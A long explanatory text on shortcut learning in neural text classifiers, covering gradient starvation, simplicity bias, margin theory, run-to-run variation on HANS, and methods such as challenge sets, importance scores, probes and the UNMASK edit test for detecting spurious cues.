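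Kasa and colleagues first trained two small networks of nearly equal size, a generative classifier and an ordinary one, on artificial data in which a spurious cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative classifier did worse on the examples where the cue was misleading, and more data didn't fully solve the problem. They explain that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including the cue, while an ordinary classifier can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

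They then had a language model rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or in the style of Shakespeare. When 90% of the positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for generative GPT-2. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, but this can't have been measured on the same test reviews as worst-group accuracy. Those reviews had random styles, so a group with zero accuracy would have limited the average to about 75%.

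Kasa and colleagues also tested models of several sizes on CivilComments. Besides the generative version of GPT-2, they tested one that reads the comment and then predicts the label as the next word. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The first three columns are for models with no pre-training.

| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
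| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label as next word | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The zero probably isn't due to identity terms, because that model's average accuracy and F1 are what a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. Among the other models, GPT-2, a generative model, was consistently worse than BERT, but having it predict the label as the next word removed the disadvantage at two of the sizes. How a developer turns a language model into a classifier can therefore matter more than whether the model learned by generating text.

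Size and pre-training made less difference here than on HANS. BERT's worst-group accuracy was about the same with 120 million parameters as with 30 million. The pre-trained BERT was less than three points better than the largest BERT without pre-training, and both pre-trained versions of GPT-2 were worse than their largest counterparts without pre-training. Kasa and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

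## How fine-tuning comes to prefer the shortcut

Pre-training makes some cues easier to extract than others, and fine-tuning then leads the classifier to rely more on the easier ones. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would lower the loss, so the weight on a strongly expressed cue can grow faster than the weight on a more reliable but weakly expressed one. A classifier with only two cues can show this.

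### A classifier with two cues

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The shortcut cue is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples. The genuine cue is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always agrees. The sizes stand for how strongly the encoder's vectors express each cue. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the score's sign. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

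$$L = E\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x}\right)\right], \qquad \nabla L = -E\left[\,q\,y\,x\,\right]$$

where *E* is the average over the training examples and *q* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, *q* is ½ for every example and the gradient is −½*E*[*yx*]. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so they start to grow at these rates:

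$$\text{shortcut: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35 \qquad \text{genuine: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$$

The less reliable cue gains weight more than five times as fast as the genuine cue because it is larger. If both cues had size 1, the less reliable cue would gain weight at a rate of 0.45 and the genuine cue at 0.5.

As the classifier becomes confident, *q* falls and the gradient shrinks. If the genuine cue still has almost no weight, the shortcut's weight stops growing at about 0.98. The classifier then gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label the shortcut indicates, so *q* is 0.05 on the ordinary examples and 0.95 on the counterexamples. The genuine cue's weight now grows at

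$$0.5 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95) = 0.0475$$

which is about a fifth of its initial rate. The two terms in the brackets are equal, so the 5% of counterexamples contribute as much as all the other examples together. The classifier is confidently wrong about them, and each one has 19 times the influence of an ordinary example.

The counterexamples can therefore still teach the classifier to use the genuine cue, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and each step computed on the whole training set, after 12 steps the shortcut contributes about 2 to the score of an ordinary example and the genuine cue contributes 0.08. The classifier starts getting the counterexamples right at about step 950, when the genuine cue finally outweighs the shortcut. Tu and colleagues saw a similar delay in real models, whose accuracy on HANS kept rising long after their accuracy on MNLI had levelled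 off.

Without counterexamples, the two weights would grow in a ratio of six to one, however long training lasted. The classifier would then get every example wrong if the shortcut's sign reversed.

Some direct evidence suggests that encoders learn easy cues first. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a similar encoder, ERNIE, to judge whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. They looked for words that appear with one label at least 80% of the time, and found at least one in 41% of the 238,766 training pairs. The training loss fell faster when these pairs came first in training, and more slowly when they came last. In two of the three test sets, such words were among the four that contributed most to a prediction about 80% of the time, far more often than randomly chosen words were. But some of these words occur only three times in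 the training data, and about a quarter of words that rare would appear with only one label by chance. Some of the fast learning may therefore be memorisation of rare words.

### Gradient starvation

The shrinking gradient has a name. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second:

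$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂* is the response to the second at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens under cross-entropy when the first feature is stronger and the two occur together in some examples.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" illustrates this preference with a small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training it for longer didn't change this, and neither did several standard methods against overfitting.

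The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that training hardly changes the features it computes. The last assumption fits BERT poorly, because fine-tuning can change a word's vector a lot. Pezeshki and colleagues' larger experiments also used images, not text. But the general mechanism doesn't depend on those assumptions, because confident correct predictions shrink the cross-entropy gradient in any network.

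Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the strong feature is just as reliable in the test data, ignoring weaker ones may protect a model from overfitting. They compare the harmful case to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Following the arrows isn't a problem in itself, but it removes the reader's incentive to learn chess.

### Simplicity bias

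The shortcut in the two-cue example has the advantage of being larger, but a cue can also have an advantage because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible. One piece is enough if positive examples have high values and negative ones have low values, but the boundary needs six if the labels alternate in seven bands along the axis.

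Shah and colleagues trained small networks on examples with one simple feature that could predict the label with 95% accuracy and 49 banded features that could each predict it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on the test set. Shuffling the simple feature across examples reduced their accuracy to 50%, so they were relying on that feature alone. The same networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple one.

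They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss instead, on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and random noise. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that some bias toward shortcuts is inevitable in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, but not in a linear one. The linear two-cue example may therefore understate the problem.

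This is hard to apply to BERT because Shah and colleagues' networks started from random weights. In a pre-trained encoder, what counts as simple depends on the vectors that pre-training produced. It isn't clear how many straight pieces a decision boundary would need to separate the vectors for "the doctor paid the actor" from those for "the actor paid the doctor". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

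### Why longer training may not help

In the two-cue example, the classifier eventually comes to rely on the genuine cue because only that cue lets it get every training example right. With real texts, it can also do this by memorising the counterexamples to the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that cross-entropy can favour memorisation even when the genuine cue predicts the label perfectly.

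In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each containing a genuine cue, a shortcut and 298 random numbers. The shortcut was ten times the size of the genuine cue and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data by using the shortcut to fit most of the examples and the random numbers to fit the rest. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it did worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

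An example's margin is its score multiplied by its correct label, *y*(*w* · *x*). Once the classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its weights, so the weights never settle. Under gradient descent, however, their proportions approach those of the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

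The two-cue example shows why this can favour the shortcut. Suppose there are 10 counterexamples and each has an incidental feature of size 5, such as an unusual name, that appears in no other example. The classifier could get a margin of 1 everywhere in either of these ways:

| Solution | Weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cue only | 2 | 4 |
| Shortcut plus memorised features | 1/3 for the shortcut, 0.4 for each of the 10 features | 1.71 |

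Memorising is easier, and the easiest solution combines the shortcut, which supplies 0.70 of an ordinary example's margin, with the genuine cue, which supplies 0.30. This classifier gets every training example right. It misclassifies a new counterexample, which has no memorised feature, because the margin is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Each counterexample added to the training set makes memorising harder, and with 25 or more the genuine cue would outweigh the shortcut.

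Puli and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Their result requires fewer than a tenth of the examples to be counterexamples, enough random dimensions to memorise them with, and a large enough shortcut. They argue that simplicity bias can't explain such cases, because both cues are equally simple.

The two theories appear to conflict because they use "margin" to mean different things. Shah and colleagues argue that networks learn a small margin when a larger one is available, while Puli and colleagues blame the pursuit of large margins. However, Shah and colleagues measure the distance from the inputs to the boundary, and Pezeshki and colleagues note that a network can maximise the margin in its internal vectors while leaving a small one in the input.

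BERT has more than enough parameters to memorise counterexamples, but developers usually fine-tune it for only a few passes over the training data, so it may stop far from the solution that the theory describes. The theory also assumes that the genuine cue determines every label, which is doubtful for a task like toxicity, where annotators disagree. When Puli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 67.8% to 69.9% under four alternative losses that discourage large margins. This suggests that margins matter in BERT too, although each figure is an average of only two runs.

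Margins are probably not the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with squared error on examples that form clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the trained network's weight for a cluster's direction has the size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi}$$

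where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples and *v* is the average variance within clusters. If *v* is 0.5, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If there is no variation within clusters, both get a weight of 1. So the majority's cue can dominate simply because the examples vary, and Lim and colleagues show that this can persist even with a penalty on large margins. The formula assumes squared error, though, and their experiments used images and points in a plane, not text.

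### A hundred fine-tuning runs

These theories predict which cue a classifier will tend to prefer, but how strongly a particular BERT model relies on that cue also depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Only the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

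All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and on average two of them gave the same label to 93% of the pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading but the hypothesis isn't an unbroken run of the premise's words. The table gives the percentages for the five kinds of pair in this category.

| Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
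|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists." "The artists saw the manager." | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised." "The author saw the judge." | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge." "The athlete saw the judge." | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor." "The student stopped the doctor." | 0 | 1 | 4 |

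The training loss gives little reason to prefer one of these models to another. The 261 pairs that contradict the word overlap heuristic make up only 0.07% of MNLI's training set, so getting them all right or all wrong barely changes a model's training accuracy. A developer who chose the best of the 100 models by its MNLI score would have little idea whether it relied on word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve) and that the model is equally likely to reach any of them. The outcome then depends on accidents such as the order of the examples. The models may instead have been learning slowly toward the same solution and been at different stages when training stopped. They trained for only three passes through the data, probably too few for accuracy on HANS to level off. The experiment doesn't distinguish these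 explanations.

Every run produced a model that relied heavily on word overlap, though the degree varied by chance. No model got more than 4% of the passive pairs right, or more than 24% of the misleading pairs for either of the other two heuristics in HANS.

Variation between runs also matters when comparing training methods. On the most variable category, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points, so if a researcher trained one model with each of two equally good methods, a 17-point difference would not be unusual.

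### How fine-tuning changes a word's vector

Other researchers have looked for the shortcut inside fine-tuned models. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with RoBERTa in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They selected Amazon reviews for training so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They also selected online comments so that every one containing "people" was toxic. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the encoder single words and recorded which other words had the most similar vectors.

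| Word | Label in training | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | Negative | "film", "music", "picture" | "flawed", "disappointing", "wasted" |
| "book" | Positive | "store", "material", "library" | "perfect", "remarkable", "amazingly" |
| "people" | Toxic | "women", "citizens", "group" | "stupidity", "idiots", "coward" |

Fine-tuning moved "movie" away from words with related meanings and toward words that express a negative opinion. The model scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same correlations. On reviews containing "book" or "movie" from an unfiltered sample, it scored 53.3%, close to guessing.

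To measure the shift, Chew and colleagues found a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. They then used a separate classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, to compare how positive the two sets of neighbours were. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "film", which they had not tied to a label, it was 0.03 in both cases. Weaker correlations, of 80% and 90%, produced smaller shifts of the same kind.

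They also found it in ordinary data. In a set of film reviews where 92% of those mentioning "Spielberg" are positive, the name's neighbours changed from other surnames, such as "Goldberg", to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable".

Chew and colleagues think the shortcut arises from this misalignment. The misalignment could also be little more than the shortcut described another way, since a classifier that labels any text with "movie" as negative must give the word a vector that its final layer classifies as negative. Their better evidence comes from an experiment that prevented the shift. When they froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer, accuracy on the unfiltered reviews rose from 53% to 77%. Changes to the encoder therefore caused much of the failure, but not all of it, because the frozen model was still 12 points less accurate on these reviews than on reviews with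 the correlations.

### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how information from a planted actor's name travels through GPT-2 to the prediction. GPT-2 is a decoder, not an encoder like BERT, so a token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it. They chose it partly because this makes the flow of information easier to follow.

GPT-2's layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. To find out which parts mattered, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on positive reviews containing the "negative" actor's name, then on the same reviews with a neutral name. They copied the output of one part at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the label scores changed.

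Three attention heads in the last two layers had the most effect, one of them much more than the others. That head attended more to the planted name than to a random name, and the information it copied favoured the negative label. This information came mainly from feed-forward blocks, especially the first. The model seems to retrieve an association with the name early on, and the late heads then carry it to the final token, where GPT-2 makes its prediction.

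To check this account, they ran the model on reviews with a neutral name and inserted only the signals that this route carries when the "negative" actor is named. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points on positive reviews and rose by 11.4 points on negative ones, compared with a fall of 19.5 and a rise of 16.6 when the name was present. The route therefore accounts for more than half of the name's effect, and the rest must come through other routes.

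Switching off the heads that most affected the label scores cut the average harm caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point, so these heads were hardly necessary for classifying ordinary reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for ones that have been switched off.

They conclude that the model makes a premature decision, because the name's vector already favours a label before the model has processed the rest of the review. This doesn't directly apply to BERT, where every token's vector can draw on the whole text from the first layer. An attention head in a late layer of BERT could copy label information from a name in the same way, but that information might also have spread to other tokens by then. The experiments cover only names, and a cue like word overlap, which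 no single token carries, would have to influence the prediction in a different way.

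## How to test whether a model uses a correlation

Eshuijs and colleagues could trace the actors' names through GPT-2 because they had planted the names themselves. A developer usually has a finished classifier and, at most, a suspicion about which cues it uses. An ordinary test set can't show whether that suspicion is right, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes about fake news and sarcasm detection. Five other tests are more informative.

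| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | Accuracy when the suspected cue is misleading | Whether the cue or some other difficulty caused the errors |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for each combination of label and cue | Why a group does badly, and how unlabelled groups do |
| Word-importance scores | An estimate of how much each word affects the prediction | Whether the word is legitimate evidence |
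| Probe | Whether the cue can be read from the model's vectors | Whether the model uses it |
| Counterfactual edit | How the prediction changes when the cue does | Whether the edit changed anything else |

The table omits hiding part of the input because this method tests the dataset, not the model. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news dataset, makes this point about its own classifier that received only the articles' metadata.

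### Challenge sets and worst-group accuracy

A challenge set shows whether a model fails when a cue is misleading, but the result may apply only to one training run. Among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, accuracy on one kind of HANS pair ranged from 0% to 66%. This variation was hard to see on the MNLI development set, where all 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 pairs had high word overlap but were not entailed, so the errors included signs of the shortcut, but too few to affect the score much.

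An average over a challenge set can also hide poor results on some types of example. In the *UNMASK* experiments, RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS over three runs. It got 81% of the misleading pairs right when the hypothesis merely reused the premise's words, but only 30% when the hypothesis was an unbroken sequence of words from the premise and 41% when it was a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

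Worst-group accuracy has a similar problem with small groups. Dividing MNLI's development set by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation gives six groups. BERT did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, with an accuracy of 62%, but there are only 87 of them. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{87}} \approx 0.052$$

or about five percentage points. RoBERTa's 71% is therefore only weak evidence that it relies less on negation. Choosing the lowest of several noisy figures also tends to make the worst group look worse than it is.

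### Word-importance scores

Importance scores rank all the words in a text by their influence on the prediction, so they may reveal cues that nobody suspects. But different methods can give very different rankings. In one film review that BERT classified, the name "Eastwood" was the most important word by one method and the least important by two others.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which methods to trust by planting shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The shortcuts used invented tokens that appeared nowhere else. In the simplest version, one token always meant the first label and another always meant the second. In the second version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the last version, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.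 The added examples increased the size of each dataset by 20%.

Two checks showed that BERT used the planted tokens. On test texts whose labels depended only on those tokens, BERT trained with the planted tokens scored at least 99.7%. BERT trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the first model could not have predicted the labels from anything else in them. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones, and a good method for ranking tokens by importance should put them first.

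Three of the methods use the gradient, which measures how much the model's score *f* would change if a token's vector *x*ᵢ changed slightly. The simplest takes the gradient's length as the token's importance:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \right\rVert_2$$

"Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the token's vector instead. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real text. The fourth method, LIME, hides random sets of words, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range over the three datasets. For integrated gradients and LIME, it shows results from one of the better settings.

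| Method, applied to BERT | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
| Gradient times input | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99 | 50–62 | 47–71 |
| LIME | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |

The simplest method, gradient length, worked best, but small changes could make it much less accurate. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the figures to between 34% and 46%. The ranking of methods also depended on the model. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient times input found the single tokens every time, while gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts.

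Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. Their results come from one training run per setting, and real cues are harder to find than invented tokens that always predict the label. Word overlap would be even harder to find, because a ranking of single words can't represent a relation between two sentences. Gradient length also can't show which label a word favours, or whether the word is a fair reason for that label. For example, "terrible" should rank highly in a negative review, even though it isn't a shortcut.

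People may also fail to recognise a shortcut in an explanation unless they already suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the cue's class.

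They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Some saw explanations of its predictions and some saw only the predictions. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people who hadn't been told about possible cues. Only one kind helped those who had, and only when the cues were visible. Adebayo and colleagues also found that importance scores could highlight a cue in models that didn't use it. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Both papers leave open how well people would detect cues in text, where a highlighted name is easier to understand than a blurred background.

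### Comparing datasets

A word that matters in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews is more likely to be a shortcut than one that matters in both. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) built a three-step search on this idea in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. In the first step, they ranked words by attention, the weight BERT's final layer gives each word when computing the summary vector. In the second, they applied the same model to another dataset and looked for words that ranked much lower there, which should filter out "good" but keep "Spielberg".

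It would also keep "delicious", which is genuine evidence but rare outside food reviews. The last step therefore replaced each word with near-synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the model's accuracy. For example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product changed the prediction from negative to positive. Crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words they judged irrelevant.

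| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78 | 100 | 100 |

These figures show that the search finds words people consider irrelevant, but not that BERT relies on them. Accuracy on kitchen reviews containing such words was 99.15%, and it was 99.21% when Wang and colleagues masked the words at test time. Because BERT made so few errors either way, masking can have changed the predicted label of at most 1.6% of those reviews.

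Biographies of surgeons and physicians gave clearer evidence. The training data contained very few female surgeons or male physicians, to make the model likely to rely on gender. Of 12 gendered words that a good model should ignore, the search placed six in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

The method needs a second dataset without the misleading correlation. Assuming one exists is reasonable for kitchen brands and restaurant reviews, but *UNMASK* points out that datasets often share a correlation because people created them in the same way. Comparing SNLI with MNLI would not expose a habit that both sets of crowd workers got from similar instructions.

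### Probes

Ravichander and colleagues give a simple example of why a successful probe isn't evidence that a model uses the information the probe detects. They trained a small network to predict whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the network's vectors far more accurately than chance.

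A probe can also detect information that was in the model before it was trained on the task. In one study of NLI models, probes for verb tense were up to 84% accurate when the models started from pre-trained word vectors, but only 60% to 63% accurate when they started from random ones. Finding a cue in a fine-tuned BERT model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it during fine-tuning.

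Ravichander and colleagues think a probe's failure to find a cue can be more meaningful than its success. If a sufficiently powerful probe can't find a cue anywhere in the vectors that a prediction depends on, the prediction probably doesn't depend on the cue.

### Why good calibration is no reassurance

Developers often check whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. It is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

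$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where *n* is the number of texts and *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in bin *m*.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can have a calibration error of zero. Suppose 90% of the reviews that mention an actor are positive, and the classifier gives each a 0.9 probability of being positive because of the name. Its confidence matches its accuracy on these reviews. If only half the reviews on another website that mention the actor are positive, its calibration error there is 0.4.

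Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, measured shortcut use in eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that mattered most to it, according to integrated gradients, were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, BERT's calibration error was only 0.01, but 97% of its predictions counted as shortcut-based.

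That percentage greatly overstates the problem because the count includes genuine evidence, such as "awesome" in "This is awesome!", and topic words, which are a sensible basis for sorting news. The method also depends on a version of integrated gradients, which did poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

Bihani and Rayz also report that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts, but their figures support this less well. On hate speech, BERT had both a high shortcut count (95%) and a high calibration error (0.36). Some of the calibration errors are also implausibly large. DeBERTa's was 0.47 on film reviews, where its F1 score works out at about 95. It would have to classify nearly every review correctly with confidence barely above 50%, which suggests a problem with how Bihani and Rayz measured confidence. Still, the example of the actor's name shows that good calibration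 doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Removing the cue

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a cue is to change only that cue and measure how the prediction changes. Someone usually has to identify the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava designed *UNMASK* to automate both the identification and the test.

GPT-4o received 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without the labels, and was asked to find recurring surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one rule returns true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against their descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing errors and duplicates reduced the 625 rules to 172.

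Ravuru and Srivastava then tested every rule against each of the three labels on 70% of the pairs. A rule passed if its odds ratio for a label was at least 1.5 and the association was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the 516 combinations of rule and label could pass by luck, so those that passed had to pass again on the other 30%. The ten cues they kept scored highest on a combination of the odds ratio, how many of the label's examples had the cue, and how often the cue predicted the label correctly.

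The next step was a quick screening of the models. A model that uses a cue should choose the associated label too often when the cue is present but that label is wrong. Both BERT and RoBERTa did this for all ten cues. But pairs with a cue may differ from other pairs in many other ways, so the errors might have had another cause.

The final step was to edit the texts. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule itself confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the new pair's label without being told what it should be. The measure of reliance is the average change in the probability of the associated label *y*ₖ between each original pair *x*ⱼ and its edited version *x*′ⱼ:

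$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p(y_k \mid x'_j) - p(y_k \mid x_j)\,\bigr]$$

A model counted as using the cue if this probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. The table gives the results, with the change in points for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
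| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in just one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
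| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

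Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is right, but this cue is poor evidence for it. Judging by the published percentages, the odds ratio of 10.01 comes from only about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. The edit test had 27 pairs, and BERT's average change was larger than for two of the cues that passed. With about 70 pairs and the same effect, this cue would have passed too, so the result is inconclusive. The difference between the models is better evidence, especially for "there" or "is" followed by "no", where the same 78 edits had a clear effect on BERT and almost none on RoBERTa.

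RoBERTa relied on all three measures of word overlap, even though it correctly labeled 81% of the first kind of misleading pair in HANS. An edit can change a probability without changing the predicted label, so a model may give weight to overlap and still reach the right answer when the grammar is clear.

### What an edit changes besides the cue

An edit may accidentally change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and judged that five no longer had their original label, although all five were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, and BERT rightly lowered the probability it gave the original label by 80 points each time, the average would fall by eight points even if BERT used no shortcut. That is about as much as it fell for most of the contradiction cues. RoBERTa did not respond to some of the same edits,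 which suggests that the effect of such mistakes is smaller than this.

Edits can also leave part of a cue behind. In a pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The rule no longer detected a negation, because "cannot" isn't on its list, but a model that associates negative wording with contradiction could still respond to the new words. In such cases the test underestimates how much the model relies on the cue.

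On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, all ten cues that Ravuru and Srivastava found passed the test when GPT-4o removed cues together. However, a single edit removed four of the ten, so the test can't show how much each of those four contributed. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured change as an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. When GPT-4o removed only one cue and left the others, BERT's response to interjections was no longer significant.

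The largest effect on CivilComments came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's estimate of toxicity by 67 points. BERT clearly uses these words, but they are also reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. The edit test can show that a model uses a correlation, but not whether the correlation is spurious.

On two sentiment datasets of film reviews, the search returned only opinion words, such as "terrible" and "superb". Ten cues passed the statistical filter on each dataset, but only five on one and eight on the other had enough examples to test. None of the 13 passed the test, and the average changes were 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since these words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

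But the results don't show that BERT ignores "terrible". The edited review still had to be negative, so it contained other evidence for the same label. An edit test measures how much a cue adds to the rest of the text, so it could also miss a real shortcut if other words in the review supported the same label.

### Cues that nobody tested

*UNMASK* can find only cues that can be written as a rule about words, lengths or counts. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic and style. A classifier could therefore treat African American English as toxic and still pass all their tests.

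The list of cues also depends on the method that proposes them. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, produced a list that shared eight of its ten cues with the original but lacked two that combined words from both sentences. On CivilComments, GPT-4o's list covered six of the eight labelled identities but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search that ranked single words found only insults and none of the identities.

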